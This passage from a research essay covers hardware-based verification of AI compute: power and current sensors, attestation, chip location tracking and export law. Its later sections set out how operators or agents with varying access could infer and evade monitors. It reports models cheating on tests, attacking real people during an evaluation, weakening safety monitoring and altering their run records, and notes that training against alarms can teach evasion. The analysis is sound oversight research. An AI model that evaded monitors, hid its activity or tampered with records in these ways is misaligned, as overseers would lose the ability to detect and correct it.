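A laboratory that monitors its own agents has little need for these signals because it can read the agents' text directly. Recovering text from a physical signal would be more useful for checking that the logs are complete. It would also be more useful to an outside verifier, though the verifier could then read customers' private conversations.

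### From content to intent

Even a perfect transcript doesn't show whether a model is lying. Suppose someone asks two agents whether they deleted a file. Both answer "no", but one of them did delete it. The two answers should load the GPU almost identically. Reading the answers more accurately wouldn't expose the lie, but a monitor can expose it by checking the file system.

A lie could leave a trace in the power draw if it changed the numbers the chip multiplies. But no one appears to have published a test of whether physical signals can reveal deception, hidden reasoning or jailbreaks in a language model.

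Researchers have looked for deception in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of models arguing for correct or incorrect answers. The classifiers did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) similarly uses internal representations to detect jailbreaks.

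These results don't carry over to a power meter. Software can read each activation separately, but a current probe records the combined effect of billions of transistors. Boxo and colleagues also found between 20 and nearly 100 patterns that distinguished deceptive answers, depending on the model, so there may be no single pattern for a current probe to detect.

A lie detector based on physical signals would also be hard to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that different kinds of deception may rely on different mechanisms inside a model. A detector could catch lies that researchers instructed a model to tell but miss lies the model told for its own reasons. Researchers would need reliable examples of the second kind, and would have to check that the detector wasn't just responding to differences in length or wording.

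Physical signals have a better chance of detecting reasoning that a model writes out but someone omits from the logs. On a chip serving one user, a verifier could compare how long decoding took with the number of tokens logged. A mismatch would show that text was missing but not what it contained.

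## Keeping the readings honest, and what is in use today

Comparing logged tokens with decoding time can expose missing text only if the timing is genuine. Most of the other detectors also depend on the verifier receiving what the sensor measured, and the experiments mostly assumed this. On a real machine, someone could alter a reading at any step between the sensor and the verdict.

| Step | Who could alter a reading from the chip's own counters | Who could alter a reading from a separate probe or meter |
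|---|---|---|
| Taking the measurement | The chip's maker, or someone who has replaced its firmware (the low-level software stored on the board) | Anyone who can reach the sensor |
| Fetching the reading | The operator, whose software asks the chip for it | Anyone who can reach the wire between the sensor and the recorder |
| Sending it to the verifier | Anyone who controls the network in between | Anyone who controls the network in between |
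| Analysing it | Whoever controls the computer that runs the detector | Whoever controls the computer that runs the detector |
| Comparing it with a reference | An operator who slipped training into the reference recordings | An operator who slipped training into the reference recordings |

With the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp propose, the readings don't pass through the operator's software, but the verifier then has to protect the probe in someone else's building.

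### Three safeguards for on-chip readings

The results Rahman and Tajdari report for their classifier depend on three safeguards against false readings. The hardware has to support these safeguards because the operator controls all the software.

The verifier needs a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with. At present, a monitoring program reads the chip's power draw from the driver and passes it on, so an operator who has modified the driver can make it report any number. Rahman and Tajdari suggest reading the counters from an enclave, an area at the level of the GPU's firmware that the operator's programs can't enter.

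The readings also need a signature, a short code that the chip calculates from each batch of readings using a secret key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip produced the signature and that nobody has changed the readings since. With each request, the verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, which the chip signs together with the readings. If an operator replays old readings, they carry an old nonce and the verifier rejects them.

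Finally, secure boot protects the monitoring program itself. When a machine starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program then does the same for the one after it. Rahman and Tajdari want these checks to cover the classifier too, because an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference. The verifier, who may be far away, also needs proof that the right programs are running. The machine can provide this proof, called attestation, by hashing the programs and signing the hash, which the verifier compares with the expected value.

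Attestation can show which chip sent a reading and which software handled it. It can't correct an inaccurate power sensor, and it provides no information about unregistered chips.

### What current chips can prove

NVIDIA's recent chips can already attest to their own firmware. According to NVIDIA, its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses this to check GPUs once a day or on demand. Software on the machine collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a key that NVIDIA has certified. An NVIDIA server compares the measurements with reference values from when the company built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

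The service offers this check on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, because Intel lists the H100 among the GPUs its own attestation service supports.

NVIDIA mentions signatures only for these integrity checks. According to TechSpot, the power and temperature readings come from a program on the host machine, which the customer manages. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects, but this doesn't prove that a given customer runs an unmodified copy. Current chips therefore support much of secure boot and can sign some statements about themselves, but they lack a protected path for reporting the counters that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs.

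The signatures are also only as trustworthy as NVIDIA, which issues the keys and runs the server. A US regulator might accept this, but China would have little reason to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for on-chip verification. Scanning a finished chip's circuits to check that they match the published design might solve this, but the report lists such scanning as an unsolved research problem.

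### Protecting a sensor outside the chip

For sensors such as a probe on a power cable, the same report suggests having both sides examine the devices and putting servers in tamper-proof enclosures, although engineers still have to develop suitable ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for a more modest standard, modelled on nuclear inspections. Equipment should be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can interfere with it without leaving a trace. A state with enough time and good tools could probably open any enclosure, but would find it harder to close it again without inspectors noticing. For example, inspectors could cover a probe and its cable with a randomly patterned seal, photograph the seal, and compare it with the photograph on their next visit.

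A broken seal is useful only if someone sees it in time. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 A100s would take about 93 days to perform 10^26 operations, the former US reporting threshold. Inspectors who visited once a year could miss the whole run, and those who came every three months might arrive just as it finished. An electronic seal could raise an alarm immediately, but the operator could cut its connection, so the verifier would need a rule for how long a sensor may go without reporting before inspectors visit.

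The operator has security concerns too. A device that supposedly measures only current could also contain a microphone or a radio transmitter, and the inspectors who maintain it would work beside the operator's most valuable machines. Both sides would therefore want to take some of the devices apart before installing the rest.

### Combining six layers

No single safeguard is reliable enough, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. The layers cover uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and the proposal draws partly on interviews with 18 experts.

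| Layer | Evidence | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of the chip's activity | Most detailed view of what the chip did | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar measurements, plus re-runs of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
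| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Relatively simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Relatively simple, with precedents | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | One state may be able to do it alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

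According to the report, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself once fully developed. Using several would provide backup if one missed a violation. If three layers each missed 30% of violations independently, together they would miss only 2.7%.

The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. According to the report, the network taps and the analog sensors will probably both need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides can secure and use to analyse the data. If an operator compromised that cluster, both layers could fail. The report also predicts that operators will be able to get around all three technical layers until research advances substantially. The other three layers require less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

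Whistleblowers and interviews are much less useful against an AI agent that acts alone, because the staff may not know what it did. However, a laboratory that monitors its own agents can trust its staff to guard the sensors, so it mainly has to stop the agent from taking over the machine that collects the readings.

Readings from one layer can also expose false readings from another. Rahman and Tajdari, citing a 2025 review of hardware-enabled mechanisms by O'Gara and colleagues, point out that if a verifier monitors the chip, the cluster and the whole building, an evader has to evade all three at once. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each draw 700 watts, and an operator makes 100 of them report only 100 watts. The building's meter reading would include 60 kilowatts missing from the chips' reports. But this is less than 1% of the GPUs' 7-megawatt total, so the verifier could notice it only by predicting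 very accurately how much power is used for cooling and lost in conversion.

### Chips designed for inspection

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or beside a chip that helps check or enforce a rule. Ansari reviewed 20 kinds of hardware-based governance, some of which use existing records, and rated how close each was to use. Companies could already use cloud billing records, which include chip-hours, power draw and network use. Power monitoring was ready to detect large computing sites but needed more work before it could identify AI training.

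Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power or systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. The experiments on chip counters, supply current and simulated buildings have since begun to do both.

On-chip metering, in which a chip reliably counts its own operations, still needs basic research and development. Ansari compares three designs:

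- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations and data transfers. Using these counters would cost least, but Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator, because engineers created the counters for debugging.
- **Many small locks.** James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, proposes spreading about 10,000 security blocks across a chip. Each would have an allowance of computation that runs down with use and needs a new licence when it runs out. The blocks would back one another up, but none would have a protective enclosure.
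- **A guarantee processor.** In a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a second processor monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. Both sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. This is easier to protect physically, but everything depends on one device, and nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* classifies FlexHEG as an off-chip network tap because the extra processor sits beside the AI chip. "Flexible" means that the rules can change, so the same hardware could count operations under one agreement and check something else under another. The hardware could also stop a chip from working, which would give whoever controlled it considerable power over other people's computers. The report suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action by such mechanisms.

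The small locks would need little space. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Development time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

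By then, they may be harder to introduce. A few companies currently make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a requirement on them would reach most of the market. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the development would take. Sensors and taps that fit existing chips avoid some of the wait, which is a good reason to develop them first.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

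A signal that exposes hidden training can also expose information an operator has good reason to keep private. Maia and colleagues' magnetic readings revealed a neural network's structure, and Nuriyev and Kulp's work suggests that precise enough measurements could reveal users' text.

Taking coarser readings reduces the risk. At 2,000 tokens a second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for a busy GPU, each power counter reading covers dozens to thousands of tokens, depending on the chip. A probe that takes 38,000 readings a second, the lowest rate Gargiulo and Kulp tested, takes 19 for every token. A filter inside the probe could discard fine detail before anyone records it, so the verifier couldn't secretly collect more than the two sides had agreed to.

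But coarse readings also hide evidence. A one-second average would almost completely hide the 50-millisecond dip that exposed disguised LoRA training. And even coarse readings show how busy a company's chips are and when it starts a large training run, which its competitors would like to know.

Another safeguard is to analyse the readings inside the data centre and release only a verdict. At two bytes per reading, the probe would produce about 6.6 gigabytes of data a day, while a yes-or-no verdict every 30 seconds amounts to 2,880 bits, or 360 bytes, a day. A verifier who rigged the detector to leak information through its verdicts would therefore get less than a paragraph of text each day.

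Both sides have to trust the computer that does the analysis, and if it gives only a verdict, a false alarm is hard to investigate. The two sides could keep the recordings on site for a limited time, in storage that neither can open alone, and examine them together after an alarm.

### What NVIDIA's tool reports

The main monitoring system in commercial use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which streams data from customers' machines to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 to help companies run large numbers of GPUs, and says it reports power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware faults, and whether the drivers and firmware are up to date.

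On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to help prevent chip smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says it will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, covered a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

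The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the total, as NVIDIA alone runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the announcement doesn't give a starting date, list the chips that the requirement covers, or explain whether the agency will receive data outside audits. Voltgrid News also reports that Reuters described the tool as new tracking technology to stop the illegal diversion of advanced chips. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

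### How accurately a chip can be located

Accounts differ on how Fleet Intelligence determines where a chip is. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers create groups and assign their own machines to them. These labels are poor evidence of location if the customer is lying. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses the delay in communications with the server.

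Delay is better evidence of a chip's location because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message and receives the chip's reply one millisecond later, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away by cable. Busy equipment and indirect routes can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, so a slow reply proves little. The reply also has to carry the chip's signature, or another machine nearby could answer in its place.

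Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The figure is for the method in general and doesn't come from a test of NVIDIA's tool. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

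A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or what it is running. A GPU in a registered building in Malaysia could be training a forbidden model for a customer in another country who rents it over the internet. Fleet Intelligence collects several of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, so NVIDIA might be able to look for training in data it already receives. But NVIDIA describes the readings as a way to save energy and find faulty or idle chips, and a dishonest operator could falsify them before they left the machine.

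### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to legally require location checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips themselves, which would be the strictest method.

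In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its announcement about neoclouds suggests that it considers at least some form of location check practical.

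The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. An exporter might therefore be able to comply by tracking its stock, without any signal from the chip.

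The government is dealing with remote use separately, by controlling who may buy or rent chips. In November, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips over the internet. One of the other bills would also restrict such access.

Rules based on how much computation goes into training a model still rely on what companies report. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari found no independent technical system for checking developers' figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

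## Whether a capable model could infer and evade the monitoring

People did all the hiding in the experiments described so far. A capable AI model might also try to hide what it is doing. To evade a physical monitor deliberately, it would have to:

1. know or guess that someone is measuring the signal
2. know what the detector looks for
3. control the hardware well enough to change the signal
4. bear the cost of doing so for as long as anyone is watching.

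A model that lacks any of these can't carry out a planned evasion, though it may still go undetected. For example, a power meter would probably not detect a lie, even if the model had no information about power meters.

### Four levels of access

The access developers give a model largely determines how many of these requirements it meets. The table is based on what each kind of access allows, not on experiments with models.

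| | Knowing about the monitor | Knowing what the detector looks for | Controlling the hardware | Bearing the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model limited to text | Can only guess, unless its context mentions the monitor | May know published designs | Almost none, apart from the length of its answers | Has no computing budget of its own |
| Agent in a sandbox | May see some on-chip readings, but not an outside probe | Same, plus anything it can find online if it has web access | Only its own programs | Limited to the time and chips allotted to its task |
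| Agent that writes and launches training jobs | May see the cluster's software and documentation | Same, plus any detector code it has permission to read | Chooses how its jobs run | Can use its allocation, but staff may notice slow jobs |
| Agent with administrator access | Can find monitoring software on the machines | Can read a detector that runs on machines it controls | Controls nearly all the software | Can use much of the site's computing power until staff notice |

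A sandboxed agent may have access to more telemetry than its developers expect. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports tests on an A100 GPU split so that several users could share it. A program without administrator rights, running in a container (a common kind of sandbox) with a small share of the chip, could read the whole GPU's power draw through NVML. In another measurement, a user account that ran nothing on the GPU read its power draw every 20 milliseconds. An agent in a similar container could presumably read the power draw too. It would learn how its own programs affect the counters, but not whether anyone else was reading them or had put a probe on the power cable.

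If an agent is permitted to launch training jobs on its machines, a detector that only separates training from inference would raise alarms constantly. The laboratory would want to know whether the agent was training the right model on the right data, which a power reading can't show. A signature check might still detect an extra job running beside the declared one.

An agent with administrator access has most of a dishonest operator's powers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson assumes that the operator controls the software on the GPU but can't touch the probe, which describes such an agent almost exactly. The experiments on operators therefore apply most directly to this kind of agent and provide very little evidence about a model limited to text.

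Even an agent with administrator access is weaker than a human operator in some ways. It can't install a battery or open a sealed enclosure unless it persuades a person to help. A company that conceals a training run from an inspector can tell its own staff why a thousand GPUs are busy, but an agent would also have to keep the staff from noticing that they were in use.

Slowing a job down to disguise it makes this harder. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested made training take about 1.4 to 3.2 times as long, so a 30-day job would take 42 to 96 days. Suppose staff have a 5% chance of noticing the job on any given day. The chance that it finishes unnoticed is

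0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% for 30 days, 0.95⁴² ≈ 12% for 42 days, and 0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 0.7% for 96 days.

A disguise that makes a job take 3.2 times as long is worthwhile only if it cuts the daily chance of detection to less than about a third of what it was, or 1.6%. This assumes that each day gives staff a new chance to detect the job, but in a few runs in the simulated buildings, the evidence did not grow however long the detector ran.

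### What a model could know

Most research on physical monitoring is public. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and the code for the workloads they tested it on, and Gargiulo and Kulp put their recordings on Hugging Face. Future models may therefore learn how these detectors work from public text in their training data. Most of the papers are too recent to be in the training data of models trained before mid-2026, but an agent with web access could look them up.

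Knowing that such detectors exist doesn't tell a model whether its own chip has one. But models often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), also applies the term to cases in which a model recognises a test without saying so. In 96% of runs in a UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

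A model may consider this possibility without acting on it. cheema cites an Anthropic study in which investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

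In a small experiment, the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

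The clue in that experiment was a line of text, which the model could read. A probe on a power cable adds no text. The answer of a model limited to text depends on its context and on the random numbers used to choose tokens, so if engineers attach a probe and the context stays the same,

P(answer | context, probe) = P(answer | context, no probe).

The vertical bar means "given", so the equation means that attaching the probe doesn't change the chance of any answer. Such a model can't limit its good behavior to times when the probe is attached, unless something in the context reveals the probe, such as a note in its standing instructions. An agent that can read the chip's counters has more information, but a coil around a cable should hardly affect those readings.

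Whether Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from ordinary use also depends on how often it suspects a test when there isn't one, which the 96% figure doesn't measure. Suppose one session in 100 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 96% of tests and 50% of ordinary sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would suspect 96 of the 100 tests and 4,950 of the 9,900 ordinary sessions, so its suspicion would be correct about 2% of the time.

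A model can be dangerous when it wrongly suspects that it is being tested. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested are therefore a poor predictor of what it will do.

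A model that assumed its power draw was always being measured might behave better everywhere. A more dangerous agent could detect when it was not being monitored, or interfere with the monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and 凤凰网 also describes OpenAI agents trying to alter records of their own runs.

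### Who has the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that "defenders are structurally favored", especially when training uses several GPUs. They argue that training always requires extra operations, and that a classifier trained on a few disguises gets better at recognising others. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful, and thought that a well-resourced state could easily spoof many simple measurements while slowing training by perhaps 20%.

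The two positions partly concern different situations. Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion holds only if the operator can't falsify the readings. Scher and Thiergart's doubts were about a verifier with little access, and they expected the measurements to become much harder to spoof if inspectors could temporarily see the operator's code. They also had no experiments on disguised training to draw on.

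The later experiments support Scher and Thiergart's view of simple detectors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, one strategy hid 88% of five-minute windows from tests for a fixed frequency without slowing the chips. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, evaders who had studied the classifier got past it up to 94% of the time.

Better detectors made hiding harder and increased the computation it required. The line tracker caught nearly all the strategies that had beaten the fixed-frequency tests, and in a small-scale trial, the strategy that worked best against it needed 93% more computation. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier missed an average of 6.2% across 14 unfamiliar kinds of single-GPU disguise designed without inside knowledge.

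Much of the disagreement depends on whether the evader or the verifier adapts last. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, the verifier always did, because the researchers retrained the classifier after seeing each new set of disguises. A real evader could wait until the verifier had installed a detector, and the verifier could then learn only from disguises that it caught or invented itself. The rates before retraining are therefore a better guide to how a detector would perform against an evader who knows it.

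A verifier that keeps its recordings can search them again with a better detector if it later learns of a new disguise. An evader would therefore have to get past detectors that nobody had built yet. A building's meter that takes two readings a second, at two bytes each, produces only about 126 megabytes a year. Keeping recordings would help a treaty inspector, who can still act on a violation months later, more than a laboratory that needs to stop an agent before it causes harm.

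On present evidence, defenders seem to have the advantage against large training runs in which many GPUs work in step, as long as the operator can't smooth the power before it reaches the meter. It is still unclear who has the advantage with small jobs on one GPU. Kimpson's signature check caught nearly all of them, but Kimpson did not test it against an operator who tailored a disguise to that detector.

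Detection rates also don't show whether an evader would accept the added cost. Scher and Thiergart considered a 30% increase in the cost of a training run well within a state's budget. A state might accept even a 93% increase for a model it considered vital to its security. An agent using someone else's chips doesn't pay for them, so extra computing matters to it mainly because staff could notice it more easily.

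### More capable evaders

All of these measurements come from contests between people. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification methods designed today may fail against much more capable AI. They quote a definition of the strongest present attackers as operations equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. If AI systems matched human experts, such an operation might look more like 100,000 AI workers. Scher and Thiergart think trying to design methods now to withstand superintelligent AI is probably futile.

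A more intelligent evader would still need energy for every operation, but it might find a way to train with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, progress would cancel out a 93% overhead in

ln(1.93) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.60 years,

or about seven months. After that, a disguised run would need no more computation than an undisguised run for the same ability needs today. AI systems that speed up research could shorten the time further. Physical cost is therefore a stronger obstacle to someone racing to build the most capable model than to someone content to reach today's level a little later.

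Verifiers could use AI too, for example to improve their detectors. But Scher and Thiergart point out that new software can't quickly fix a weakness in hardware that takes years to replace, and that a misaligned AI used by the verifier might sabotage the monitoring. They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, so that a dishonest operator couldn't use them to cheat. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for future ones.

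### Secret and published detectors

Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster scenario for governance if a developer steals the regulator's classifier and designs a training run to evade it. They nevertheless published their own classifier and invited other researchers to defeat it.

The results show that keeping the detector's design secret has some value. Even after retraining, the classifier did worse against unfamiliar disguises designed with inside knowledge than against most others. A model that had never seen the design would also have to guess which parts of the signal mattered.

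But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding a detector's mistakes. Because Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings, Kimpson could discover that one of their classifiers misclassified prompt processing as training. If an inspectorate had kept the classifier secret, it might have learned of the problem only after accusing an honest operator. A government accused of violating a treaty on the basis of a secret detector would also have good reason to reject the result.

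Secret details of the monitoring can also leak without the verifier knowing. An agent with administrator access could read a detector stored on the machines it controls, so a laboratory should run the detector on separate computers. Removing papers about monitoring from a model's training data would protect less, since an agent might still find them online.

It is safer to test a detector on the assumption that the evader knows its design. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* does this, so its detection rates already account for disclosure, at least for the evasion strategies it tested. A detector can still work after its design is disclosed if evading it requires making the computation less efficient, rather than just knowing a quirk in the classifier.

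A verifier could publish the method but keep some local details private, such as the times of extra checks. It could also keep private a site's list of equipment frequencies to ignore, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that an operator who knew the list could exploit it. Random checks are useful because their timing stays unpredictable even when everyone knows the rules.

### Training a model against the alarms

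If a laboratory uses a monitor's alarms to train a model to behave better, it could also teach the model to evade the monitor. In training by trial and reward, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If an alarm lowers the score, the model can raise its score just as much by misbehaving in ways that don't set off the monitor as by not misbehaving.

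Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 test runs and the monitor catches 950 of them. Suppose training on the alarms then reduces the kind of misbehaviour the monitor catches by a factor of 100 and has no effect on the kind it misses.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that the monitor catches | 950 | About 10 |
| Misbehaviour that it misses | 50 | 50 |
| Share caught | 95% | About 16% |

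Misbehaviour has fallen by a factor of about 17, but alarms have fallen by a factor of 100, so the model looks much safer than it is, and the monitor now misses most of the remaining misbehaviour. The outcome could be better than this if the penalty discourages both kinds of misbehaviour, or worse if the model switches from one to the other.

If training penalised a model for setting off alarms, the model could learn to evade the monitor without knowing what it measured, how it worked, or even that it existed. Training would reinforce whatever behaviour had avoided the penalty, even if the model's context never mentioned a sensor. An agent that launches its own jobs would have much more to learn this way than a model limited to text, which can hardly affect its power draw.

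Good behaviour that a model learns under monitoring may not carry over to its ordinary work, and peralice's results give some reason for concern. On most tasks in a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and sometimes described its own solutions falsely. A model that had learned to recognise tests might behave like this, but the experiment involved no physical monitor and doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

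A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by using alarms to stop jobs and start investigations, but leaving them out of the training score. It would also have to watch for the same effect arising more slowly, because staff who repeatedly discard versions of a model that set off alarms also favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a small agent on isolated machines, one with the monitor's alarms counted in its training score and one without. They would then compare how often each copy misbehaved and how often a second monitor, not used in training, caught it. They would need complete records of each copy's actions to count the misbehaviour that both monitors missed.
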